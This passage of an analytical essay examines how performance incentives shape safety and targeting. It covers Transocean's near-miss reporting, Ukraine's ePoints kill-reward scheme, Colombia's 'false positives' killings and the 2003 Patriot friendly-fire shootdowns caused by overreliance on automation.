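The CSB (2012) concluded that the measures BP and Transocean used did not focus adequately on the hazards that cause major accidents. Its investigators suggested tracking indicators such as how quickly crews respond to a kick, an unexpected flow of oil or gas into the well. Transocean said that it was pleased the CSB had recognised its commitment to personal safety and that it would review recommendations on process safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill*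 (2012).

The bonus formula does not explain why the well blew out, but it is relevant to weapons because a unit can make very few small mistakes and still be exposed to a rare, catastrophic one. An air-defence battery might go years without a recorded error while its software has a fault that misclassifies friendly aircraft in unusual conditions.

### A near miss that people did report

About four months before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the crew of another Transocean rig, the Sedco 711, lost control of a well in the North Sea. According to the CSB (2016), the crew had tested a barrier in the well and then explained away signs that it was failing. A contractor monitoring the fluids reported an increase, but the driller attributed it to something else. The incident caused 11 days of lost time and cost about €5.2 million.

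Transocean and its client, Shell, investigated the North Sea incident. Transocean prepared a warning for its Gulf of Mexico rigs in April 2010, but the Deepwater Horizon crew never received it. The manager responsible for forwarding it was on holiday, and neither he nor his stand-in sent it on. The Gulf version also left out most of the lessons in the North Sea version, including that the crew there had wrongly trusted a tested barrier.

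A reporting bonus would have made little difference here, because people had already reported the near miss. Transocean needed someone with a duty to check that each crew had received the warning and acted on it.

### Paying for reports

GAO estimated that 14% of US manufacturers rewarded safe behaviour in 2010. Nearly 70% of those manufacturers rewarded workers for suggesting safety improvements. Under OSHA's 2018 memorandum, employers may always reward workers for reporting hazards and near misses. These rewards avoid the main fault of an injury-rate bonus because workers gain by reporting.

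Paying for safety reports can fill a reporting system with trivial cases. Suppose a hospital starts paying trainee doctors $20 for each report, and the number rises from 50 to 200 a month. The number that reveal a problem worth fixing rises only from 20 to 30. If staff can investigate only 60 reports a month and choose them at random, they will now find about nine of these problems, whereas before they could investigate every report and find all 20. To know whether the payments had made patients safer, the hospital would have to count the problems it fixed and check patient records for harm, not just count reports. It would also have to see what happened to reporting when the payments stopped.

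Paying only for useful reports would reduce the number of unhelpful ones, but would also discourage people from mentioning something they were unsure about. A small payment is unlikely to persuade people to report their own serious mistakes if they expect punishment. Most manufacturers in GAO's survey had disciplinary systems, so a worker who admitted to breaking a rule might receive a formal warning even if the report earned a gift card.

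### Protection instead of payment in aviation

Aviation has dealt with that fear by limiting punishment. Since 1976, the US space agency, NASA, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report unsafe events, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. If someone unintentionally breaks a flying rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally does not fine them or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

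The system doesn't pay people to report, but it offers them a personal benefit. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude may value keeping a licence far more than a small bonus. The benefit is also greatest for people who report their own mistakes, and a flat payment for every report is least likely to persuade them.

As with injury records, a change in the number of reports does not show whether flying has become safer. Pilots may also report minor deviations mainly to protect themselves from a penalty.

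Military operators could receive similar protection for honest mistakes that harmed nobody. It would work only if they trusted that their reports would not reach the officers who decide their promotions. This is harder to guarantee in a small unit, where the time and details of an engagement may identify the operator even if the report omits their name.

### Whether pay weakens a sense of duty

Many people report hazards because they think it is part of their job, and an employer who pays for reports might crowd out that sense of duty. The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They gave 160 Israeli students a test of 50 questions. All received a fee for taking part, and some also earned money for each correct answer. Students without this extra pay averaged about 28 correct answers. Those who earned a tenth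 of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23, while those who earned one or three shekels averaged between 34 and 35.

In "Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All" (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), larger payments produced better results than no payment on a test, but not when pairs of teenagers collected donations for charity. Unpaid pairs raised about 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for pairs who earned 1% of what they collected and 219 for pairs who earned 10%. Reporting a hazard is more like collecting for charity than taking a test, because people do it at least partly for others. However, the experiments were short and do not show how professionals respond to pay over several years.

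Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments on rewards and later interest in a task. People who had been rewarded for performing well later spent less of their free time on the task, by about 0.28 standard deviations. This measures what people do once the reward is gone, not how well they work while they can still earn it. Deci and his colleagues found no loss of interest for dull tasks. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), who disputed the wider conclusion, found that rewards increased later interest in dull tasks.

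Operators get little enjoyment from watching a quiet display, so a bonus may be less likely to crowd out their existing motivation for that task. The risk may be greater for reporting mistakes and helping colleagues, which depend more on a sense of duty.

Pay and a person's own motivation can also work together. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) combined 183 studies covering more than 200,000 people and found that those who were more interested in their work performed better whether or not they had a financial incentive. Interest was more closely related to the quality of work, and incentives to its quantity. Most of this evidence is correlational, so good performance may also have made people more interested. If the pattern holds for safety reports, payment is more likely to increase the number of reports than to make each one more careful and candid.

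## Military rewards for confirmed kills in Ukraine and Colombia

Ukraine rewards military units for confirmed kills, and Colombia's army did something similar in the 2000s. Like the rewards for low accident counts in the previous section, these depend on what is recorded. Colombian soldiers killed thousands of civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Ukraine tries to prevent false claims by requiring video of each strike.

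Both countries rewarded people for hitting targets, not for catching a machine's mistakes. The comparison with autonomous weapons is still useful because some of the Ukrainian drones use AI to recommend targets, and the operator who decides whether to strike belongs to the unit that earns the reward.

### From a strike to a delivery

Ukraine began testing its Army of Drones Bonus scheme, usually called ePoints, in August 2024, according to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025). After hitting a target, often with a small drone that its pilot steers by camera, a unit uploads the evidence to Delta, the military's battlefield-management system. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* explains that each claim needs at least two videos. One usually comes from the attacking drone, whose picture cuts out on impact, and the other from a surveillance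 drone that films the result.

Analysts in Kyiv watch the videos, decide whether the unit hit or destroyed the target, and award points. The unit spends the points at Brave1 Market, a state-run online shop for drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment. The unit orders directly from the manufacturer, and a state system called DOT-Chain Defence handles payment and delivery, according to *Through Brave1 Market, military ordered over 500 thousand drones for combat points*.

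The points belong to the unit and are not personal pay. Petrov, in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*, describes them as a closed currency that units can spend only in the marketplace. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, units could previously convert points into cash, which many used to buy equipment. Soldiers still have a personal interest in the points, since drones bought with them may help keep soldiers alive and the government publishes a ranking of units. Because the whole unit gains, soldiers also have a reason not to question a comrade's doubtful claim.

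### What each target is worth

The government classifies the full list of reward values, so the known ones come from officials' examples and soldiers' accounts. The table combines figures from the BBC, Petrov, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025), and Laichter's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026).

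| Target | Points in 2025 | Points in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian infantryman killed | 2 at first, then 6, then 12 from September | 12 |
| Tank damaged or immobilised | 20 | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40, but 8 according to a soldier in August | 40 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 | Twice as many as an infantryman, from April |
| Soldier captured | Ten times as many as a kill; 120 by November | Not published |
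| Jet-powered attack drone shot down | Not published | Five times as many as a piston-engined one, from December |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. The government may have cut the reward for a tank to eight points and later restored it, or the soldier may have been wrong. In April 2026 the Ministry of Defence presented the doubled reward for drone operators as new, but doubling 12 points gives 24, one less than the 25 The Guardian had reported five months earlier.

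The National Guard's units had accumulated more than 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). At that rate, a point is worth about $115, an infantryman about $1,400, a destroyed tank $4,600 and a prisoner $13,800. These amounts are far larger than the few pence per answer in the AI-advice experiments, although no individual receives them.

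A change in the tariff can greatly affect what a unit can buy. A Vampire, a heavy bomber drone, cost 43 points in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of a Politico report. To buy one, a unit would need to kill 22 infantrymen at two points each, eight at six points, or four at 12 points.

The scheme has spread beyond drone strikes. By November 2025, reconnaissance units could earn points for marking a target that another unit then hit, and logistics teams could earn them for sending supplies by robot. The government was also rewarding the use of drones with AI that recommends targets and steers the drone in the last moments of flight. In its announcement *Updated e-Points system*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence added snipers, army aviation and the mobile crews that shoot down attack drones, and introduced extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems.

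### How large the scheme has become

About 95% of Ukraine's drone units had joined the ePoints system by April 2026, according to *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026). Since January, units had ordered equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias, and suppliers had delivered more than 181,000 items. The article converts this sum to about $319,000, which would put the average price of a delivered item below $2.

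The correct figure is about a thousand times larger. Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinští velitelé objednali za bojové body techniku za 21 miliard* (2026) converts a dollar sum and a hryvnia sum into Czech koruna, which implies a rate of about 44 hryvnias to the dollar. At that rate, 14 billion hryvnias is about $315 million.

In August 2026, the Ministry of Defence said that units had ordered equipment worth $1 billion in the marketplace's first year. More than 400 units had received about 500,000 drones, robots and electronic systems. *Military has ordered over 590,000 UAVs through Brave1 Market* (2026) gives a later total that covers only drones ordered in the first nine months of 2026.

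*What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine's unique 1,800-item weapons store?* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that orders had passed $2 billion by November. If that total counted the same thing as the August total, units must have ordered about $300 million of equipment a month in between, compared with a previous monthly record of about $113 million, in June. The November total may therefore include purchases made with ordinary money, which the marketplace also accepts.

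The totals show that units use the scheme heavily, but not that it makes them fight better. Units also receive drones from central supply and donors. In mid-2025, Shevko reported that many units got only about 20% of their drones through the scheme.

### Did tripling the reward double the kills?

Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme as minister for digital transformation and later became defence minister, said that raising the reward for an infantryman from two points to six had doubled the number of enemies killed in one month. If true, this would be a stronger response to a reward than almost any found in laboratory studies. But the ministry counts only kills that units can prove, so its total, like a company's injury record, also depends on how much people report.

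Suppose drone crews kill 1,000 infantrymen a month and film 40% of the deaths well enough to claim them. The ministry records 400 kills. After the reward triples, crews keep a second drone overhead more often and film 80%. The ministry now records 800 kills a month, although crews still kill 1,000.

A higher reward would give crews good reason to film more carefully. It might also lead them to attack infantry instead of vehicles, which would increase kills without increasing total damage to the enemy. At the same time, more units were joining the scheme, drone production was growing, and Russia was sending more small groups of soldiers forward on foot and on motorcycles, which gave drone crews more infantrymen to attack. Fedorov did not compare units that had the higher reward with similar units that did not.

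Those who submitted and verified the claims also had an interest in the result. Units gain from the claims they submit. According to Shevko, teams from Fedorov's ministry and the state communications service verified the claims. These teams had no obvious reason to favour one brigade over another, but the ministry was promoting the scheme.

The second rise, from six points to 12 in September 2025, is also hard to interpret. Ukrainian officials said that competing drone teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers that month, twice as many as the previous October. The Guardian attributed this partly to the higher reward, but officials said that the number of participating units had also grown, from 95 in August to 400 by early November. Those numbers are uncertain, because Shevko had already counted more than 420 units in June. The officials may have been counting only units that had joined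 the version relaunched on 1 August.

The official count kept rising while the reward stayed at 12 points. In *Ukraine Must Maintain Leadership and Prevail in Every Cycle of Technological Development* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky put the number of soldiers killed or badly wounded in December at 35,000. The figure for March was just over 35,300. If these figures are comparable with September's, the count nearly doubled in the three months to December with no change in the reward, so either something else caused the increase or units took that long to respond to the 12-point rate.

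Russian tactics and the season are both plausible reasons. The Washington Post notes that Russia was sending masses of troops against Ukrainian positions, and that its losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there are fewer leaves to hide under. An analyst told the newspaper that Ukraine's casualty figures are hard to interpret because they do not separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to fight.

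There is better evidence that the points change which targets units choose. In Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says units used to concentrate on what was in front of them. She thinks the newer rewards encourage them to attack harder targets, such as barracks and trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who analyses lessons for his regiment, says the points have "absolutely" changed what soldiers go after. His unit benefits from the scheme, but he is also in a position to know how crews choose targets.

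In a proper test, the government would raise the reward for a randomly chosen half of the brigades first. Researchers would then compare the two halves' results, using surveillance footage that nobody had submitted for points. A government at war may reasonably refuse to wait for such a test, but without one it cannot know how many extra kills the higher reward produced.

### Unfilmed kills and neglected targets

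Requiring video of each kill prevents many false claims but also leaves real successes unrewarded. A pilot called Denys told Shevko that his crew had hit 11 infantrymen, seven motorcycles and three other vehicles. He said crews often lack one of the two videos they need. The attacking drone may lose its signal too early, or the surveillance drone may be busy directing artillery. A soldier in another regiment said that missions 10 to 15 kilometres behind the front did not count because nobody could confirm them.

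To get a kill confirmed, crews can keep a surveillance drone filming a target they have already destroyed, even when another unit needs the drone to watch for an attack. The footage also has military value because it shows commanders which weapons work. But a crew that chooses targets because they are easy to film is pursuing rewards at the expense of the battle.

It can also be hard to decide which unit deserves credit, because artillery, mortars and several drones may all hit the same group of soldiers. One soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Attacking a disabled vehicle wastes a drone. The video of the strike may be genuine, but an analyst would need earlier footage to see that the vehicle was already disabled.

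The early tariff also drew crews' attention away from infantry. Shevko reports that some crews chased armoured vehicles while Russian soldiers on foot came dangerously close. Commanders raised this with the commander-in-chief at a meeting, and the reward for killing an infantryman went up. Another officer then complained that the new tariff undervalued skilled drone operators and air-defence systems as targets. The government later raised the reward for killing drone operators, but crews had spent some time pursuing the wrong targets before each correction.

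The multitask result predicts this when some duties earn a reward and others do not. Shevko also describes units that kept intelligence from their neighbours, and others that moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, leaving positions exposed. Awarding points to reconnaissance units for targets that others hit may have made units less likely to withhold intelligence. Exposed positions are harder to prevent with points, because a crew that guards a quiet sector well may have no hits to film.

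Rewards can also widen the gap between strong and weak units, because a unit needs drones to earn the points that buy more of them. Two units earned 18% of the 914,101 points that Petrov reports for one May. Sending equipment to the units that use it best may be efficient, but past points also depend on how many drones a unit started with and how many targets came within its range. A new unit in a quiet sector may have earned few points by the time Russia attacks there, when it needs drones most.

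Some commanders think critics exaggerate these problems. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who leads the Achilles drone unit, blames the problems on a minority of selfish commanders. He describes two units that each insisted the other take credit for a vehicle. He told The Guardian that his crews sometimes receive orders to attack low-scoring targets and must put the task before the points. Another commander said the competition stops as soon as Russia launches an offensive. These accounts are believable for well-led units, but both men command units whose rankings depend on the scheme.

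Soldiers disagree about the morality of the scheme too. One told the BBC that it came from a "twisted mental habit" of turning everything into profit. Others mainly see it as a way to replace lost equipment, and a soldier with the callsign Jack said it motivated worn-out men when little else could. In *War Games*, Shuster raises the concern that it may desensitise soldiers to killing. Fedorov said officials had become "pretty much emotionless" about pricing lives because they were looking for ways to stop an enemy that would otherwise kill soldiers and civilians.

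The most serious accusation, that soldiers upload faked videos, seems to come from a Russian forgery. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* traces it to a fake Telegram channel. The video making the accusation named no authors, used what was probably an AI-generated voice and referred to a website that does not appear to exist. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency, so it is not neutral, but it gives specific reasons for rejecting the story. Its findings discredit this accusation but don't rule out that some units have submitted false claims.

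### Capture, rescue and strikes called off

Ukraine's scheme rewards some forms of restraint. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. A crew that cared only about points should attempt a capture whenever it had more than a one in ten chance of succeeding, even if a failed attempt let the soldier escape. In practice, a capture also takes time and may endanger Ukrainian soldiers, so crews will often need better odds.

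Since December 2025, units have also been able to earn points for evacuating wounded people with ground robots, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026).

None of the published point values is for correctly calling off a strike. The classified tariff might include one, but it would be difficult to verify that the operator was right. Suppose a drone's AI marks a figure in a field as an enemy soldier, and the operator thinks it may be a farmer. If the operator calls off the strike, the video may never show who the person was. If the operator strikes and the person proves to be a soldier, the unit has evidence worth 12 points.

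The published values do not include a deduction for hitting the wrong person. An operator who is 70% sure that the figure is a soldier would earn an average of 8.4 points by striking and none by holding back. Points alone would favour a strike whenever the expected reward exceeded the cost of the drone. Operators also have orders, the laws of war and their own consciences to consider, but in a doubtful case the points encourage them to attack.

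Units also have an incentive to kill rather than wound, because they earn 12 points for a dead soldier and eight for a wounded one, according to NDTV. International law forbids attacking a soldier whose wounds have put him out of action and who is not resisting. It is unclear whether a unit can claim the extra four points by striking a wounded soldier again. Giving the same reward for both would remove that reason to do so.

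The government also uses the strike records to train AI models, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports. If the records contain many successful strikes and few cases where operators rightly refused to strike, a model trained on them will have little chance to learn when not to strike. The government could correct this by adding examples of refused targets, but crews would have to record them first.

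### Rewards for bodies in Colombia

In Colombia, soldiers benefited from reported deaths, and nobody independently checked who had died. President Álvaro Uribe took office in August 2002 and intensified the war against the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group. Commanders judged units largely by the number of guerrillas they reported killing. Soldiers who produced bodies could receive leave, medals or help towards promotion.

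The Colombian state also offered cash for information that led to the capture or death of guerrillas. A secret Ministry of Defence directive of November 2005 set the reward for an ordinary fighter at about 3.8 million pesos, equal to ten months' minimum wage. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, distinguished these formal rewards for civilians from the informal ones for soldiers, and criticised the lack of oversight of the payments.

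Some soldiers and their accomplices found it easier to kill civilians than guerrillas. Recruiters lured poor young men away from home with offers of work. Soldiers then shot them, dressed some in combat clothing, put weapons beside the bodies and reported a battle. Colombians call the victims "false positives" because the army described a successful result as a positive.

The practice became a national scandal in 2008, when the bodies of young men from Soacha, a poor city beside Bogotá, were found hundreds of kilometres away near the Venezuelan border. The army had reported them as combat deaths. That October, the government dismissed 27 members of the military, including three generals.

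In 2021, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created after Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with the FARC, counted at least 6,402 victims between 2002 and 2008. The tribunal compared records from prosecutors, a state centre for historical memory and human rights organisations. Prosecutors had previously identified 2,248 victims over a longer period, from 1988 to 2014. The difference shows how incomplete one official record can be, even when investigators are looking for the crime.

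### Weak courts and ambitious colonels

The killings began before the 2005 directive, and the war changed in other ways after 2002, so a rise in the national total cannot show what the rewards caused. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson, Robinson, Romero and Vargas, 2020) instead compares changes across municipalities. It tests whether false positives rose more where local courts were weak, and where colonels rather than generals commanded more of the brigades. Colonels had more to gain from a good record because they were still competing to become generals.

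Suppose false positives rise from one to two per ten municipalities where courts work well, and from one to four where they work badly. Heavier fighting across the country might explain the rise of one that both groups share. The extra rise of two in places with weak courts is the estimate of how much weak courts mattered during the incentive period, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

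Acemoglu and colleagues found that abuses increased significantly more in municipalities with weaker judicial institutions and in those where colonels led a larger share of the brigades. In the latter group, local judicial institutions also got worse during the period, and security did not noticeably improve.

The finding about colonels suggests that a commander's own prospects mattered, which makes it harder to blame the killings on weak courts alone. But the army did not assign colonels at random, and it may have sent them to places that differed in ways the statistics missed. The estimates also show where the killings rose most, but they do not measure how many of the 6,402 people would have lived without the rewards.

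Where courts are weak, relatives may be less willing to report a murder because they distrust the judge or fear the soldiers. Records would then miss more killings in those areas, and the true difference in killings between areas with weak and strong courts could be larger than the measured one.

In November 2007, Colombia's military leadership told units to value demobilisations above captures, and captures above deaths in combat. False positives fell sharply after the 2008 scandal. The new priorities, the dismissals, press attention and fear of prosecution may all have helped. As with the Air Force after Malmstrom, too much changed at once to tell which measure worked.

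### What a video can and cannot prove

Ukraine's scheme makes the Colombian fraud much harder. A Colombian unit controlled the body, the scene and the first account of what had happened, whereas a Ukrainian unit has to send footage from before and after a strike to analysts outside its chain of command. Ukrainian units also mostly strike an invading army near a front line, while Colombian soldiers were fighting guerrillas who could look like civilians. None of the reports on ePoints describes units murdering civilians for points.

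Confirming that someone had died would not have stopped the Colombian killings, because the deaths were real and soldiers lied about who the victims were and how they died. Investigators had to identify the dead, speak to their relatives and establish where the victims had been in the days before. Two short videos may not show who a person was or how they died if the person's clothes are misleading or the recording starts too late.

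| Problem | Can analysts detect it from the unit's videos? |
|---|---|
| A unit invents a strike | Usually, unless the footage is a good forgery |
| Two units claim the same strike | Yes, if analysts compare times and places |
| A unit hits a vehicle that is already disabled | Only with earlier footage |
| The person killed was a civilian | Sometimes, but not from appearance alone |
| A crew ignores a more dangerous target | No, unless the target is also in view |
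| An operator wrongly calls off a strike, or rightly does so | No, because there is no strike to submit |

Even good analysts may have too little time to check every claim. Fedorov reported more than 151,200 targets struck in March 2026, or almost 4,900 a day. If each needed a separate claim and five minutes of review, the reviews would occupy about 50 people for eight hours every day. Rushed analysts might approve familiar-looking claims without examining them closely, much as operators can come to do with a machine's recommendations.

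Reviewers also see only the videos that units choose to submit, and units have no reason to submit footage of a mistake. An outside team could instead draw flights at random from complete recordings, including flights that earned no points. It would then see some of the wrongful strikes, neglected targets and decisions to turn back that points claims leave out. A unit could still switch off a recorder or blame a lost signal, so the team would also have to investigate missing footage.

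## Patriot crews in 2003 and the failures that money could not have reached

Crews of the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, supervise a computer that picks targets and can fire at them by itself, whereas Ukrainian drone pilots usually attack targets that people have picked. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews received no bonus for catching the computer's mistakes, so the incidents can't show how well a bonus would work. But several inquiries traced the causes, so we can ask which of them an operator could have changed by trying harder.

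### What the crew supervises

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control van in which two people run the air battle. The computer classifies each object the radar tracks, using its flight path and other signs, including whether it answers a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. The crew sees each classification as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The icon does not show how close the object came to being classified differently.

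John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, explains Patriot's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If Patriot mistakes a friendly aircraft for a threat, an operator who does nothing therefore prevents it from firing in semi-automatic mode but allows it to fire in automatic mode. In both modes, operators can still abort a missile in flight.

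Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement.

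In 2003, Patriot was used to stop ballistic missiles, though crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days, at least eight of them successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

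### A Tornado taken for a missile

On the night of 22 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. Its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer an IFF query, and the crew fired, killing both airmen.

The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery lacked the codes for a second IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way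 from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The crew had followed the rules of engagement. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed.

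US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed IFF for the misidentification, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence by the crew, and nobody was disciplined.

The sources also disagree about how long the crew had. The British board says about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the computer's classification to the aircraft's destruction, which is compatible with the British figure because it includes the missile's flight. Hawley's figure conflicts with the British one unless it covers only the last step of the decision. A crew might have had time to radio the neighbouring battery in a minute, but could have done little more than read the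 icon in ten seconds.

### An order to get ready

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala, in central Iraq. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptors killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier.

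Central Command's account differs, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news report from NBC News Clone. It said that two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and that the command post needed to launch quickly but violated the procedure for readying the launchers. Hawley wrote in 2017 that radar interference had created a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead. In 2007, however, he had written that the system misclassified the aircraft.

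If both batteries reported a false track, a conscientious operator who asked the other battery for confirmation would have received the same wrong answer.

The Army's board of inquiry thought the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley considers this hindsight. There was also very little time to abort. White's father said the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch.

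### Crews who had learned to trust the system

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". For what became the Patriot Vigilance project, Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and observed training. Four decades earlier, researchers at Fort Bliss had paid trainees to watch a ring of lamps.

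The team put most of the blame on decisions made years before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers had not fully fixed the fault, and warnings about it had not reached the crews' training or procedures. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. It also put inexperienced people in key positions.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes how automation had turned operators into monitors. Designers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than people, then leave a person to judge when the machine is wrong. That person needs to understand both the machine and the wider battle, but gets less practice at either than someone who runs the engagement by hand.

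The crews' training had not caught up with this change. According to an Army briefing in July 2003, training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills officers needed to keep track of friendly aircraft had "atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard" (Hawley and Mares, *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, 2007). The British board called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", but noted that the training had not focused on recognising when the system's warning was false. Both boards' descriptions can be accurate if the crew had completed the required training and the requirement was too low.

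### Which causes effort could have changed

The table sorts the causes by what a more motivated operator could have done about them during the watch.

| Cause | Evidence from 2003 | Could more effort have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of attention | The crews saw the tracks and acted on them | Little to gain |
| Machine error | Broad missile criteria, and probably a false track | No, though an operator could have doubted the result |
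| Missing information | Failed IFF, missing codes and poor communications | Partly, by asking others if time allowed |
| Poor training | Rote drills and no warning of known faults | Hardly, once the watch had begun |
| Rules and doctrine | Crews could fire in self-defence, and had learned to fire early | No, though the rules allowed a crew to wait |
| Time pressure | Between seconds and about a minute | No |
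| Confusion about the mode | The director did not expect his order to cause a launch | Partly, by checking the mode first |

The first row is the most surprising, given how much of the research on vigilance concerns people who miss a signal. Vane complained of a "lack of vigilance", but he also described an "absolute trust in automation", and the second phrase fits the public accounts better. The crew that fired on the Tornado was attentive enough to send an IFF query. Their failure was overreliance on automation, which can occur even when a crew is alert. The full US inquiries are classified, however, so they may describe lapses that the public versions leave out.

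### The case for a detection bonus

Counting rows understates what effort could have achieved. An accident with eight contributory factors may need all eight, so removing any one could prevent it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not repair the aircraft's IFF or rewrite the system's criteria for identifying missiles, but they could have waited. Waiting takes no special skill, and the British board thought it would probably have saved the aircraft. A bonus for catching the machine's errors would have given the crew a reason to wait, although their training encouraged them to fire early.

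A bonus might also have changed what crews did before the war. Near misses with friendly aircraft had been reported in 1991, and the IFF system had performed badly in many exercises. Operators who could earn money by catching the system's mistakes might have collected these reports, learned which tracks to doubt and pressed their officers for better training.

An operator who trusts the system expects to earn almost nothing by doubting it. If a crew believed that one warning in 1,000 was false, a $10,000 bonus for catching a false one would add an average of $10 to the value of waiting. In the other 999 cases, the crew would expect a missile to be heading for their own radar.

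Better information would have helped the crews more than performance pay. US Patriot units made 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. At that error rate, with all outcomes weighted equally, the best criterion for objecting to an engagement is 4.5, compared with 999 for an error rate of one in 1,000. For incentives alone to bring an operator who believed the one-in-1,000 rate down to 4.5, hits and misses would have to count 222 times as much as the other outcomes. Two errors are too few to give a reliable rate, and nobody knew the rate in advance, but the Army knew from its tests that the system misclassified tracks and could have told the crews.

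Information would also have helped crews be more selective about which labels to doubt. Doubting the label "anti-radiation missile" carried little risk when the flight path could as easily belong to an aircraft coming in to land, but doubting "ballistic missile" was dangerous because nine such tracks were real. A bonus that made crews slower to fire at everything could have let a missile through.

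Performance pay could have done least to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown. The tactical director did not think he was launching missiles, so he had no launch decision to reconsider until they were in the air. Clearer wording for his order, or a more obvious display of the system's mode, would have helped more.

Operators would seldom have had a chance to earn the bonus. The Army had up to 40 batteries in the war, so two errors in 30 days means one for every 20 batteries, not counting any that crews caught before firing. At that rate, most crews would have finished the war without seeing an error.

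A different kind of pay might have helped crews gain experience. Hawley wrote in 2017 that operators still moved on before they became truly proficient, and Hawley and colleagues listed problems with trainees' motivation to develop as professionals among three main obstacles to better crews. Extra pay for staying in the job and passing harder qualifications would address both problems, even if the operator never saw the machine make a mistake.

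### What the Army changed

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. No more missiles came, so the war did not show what harm the restriction might have done.

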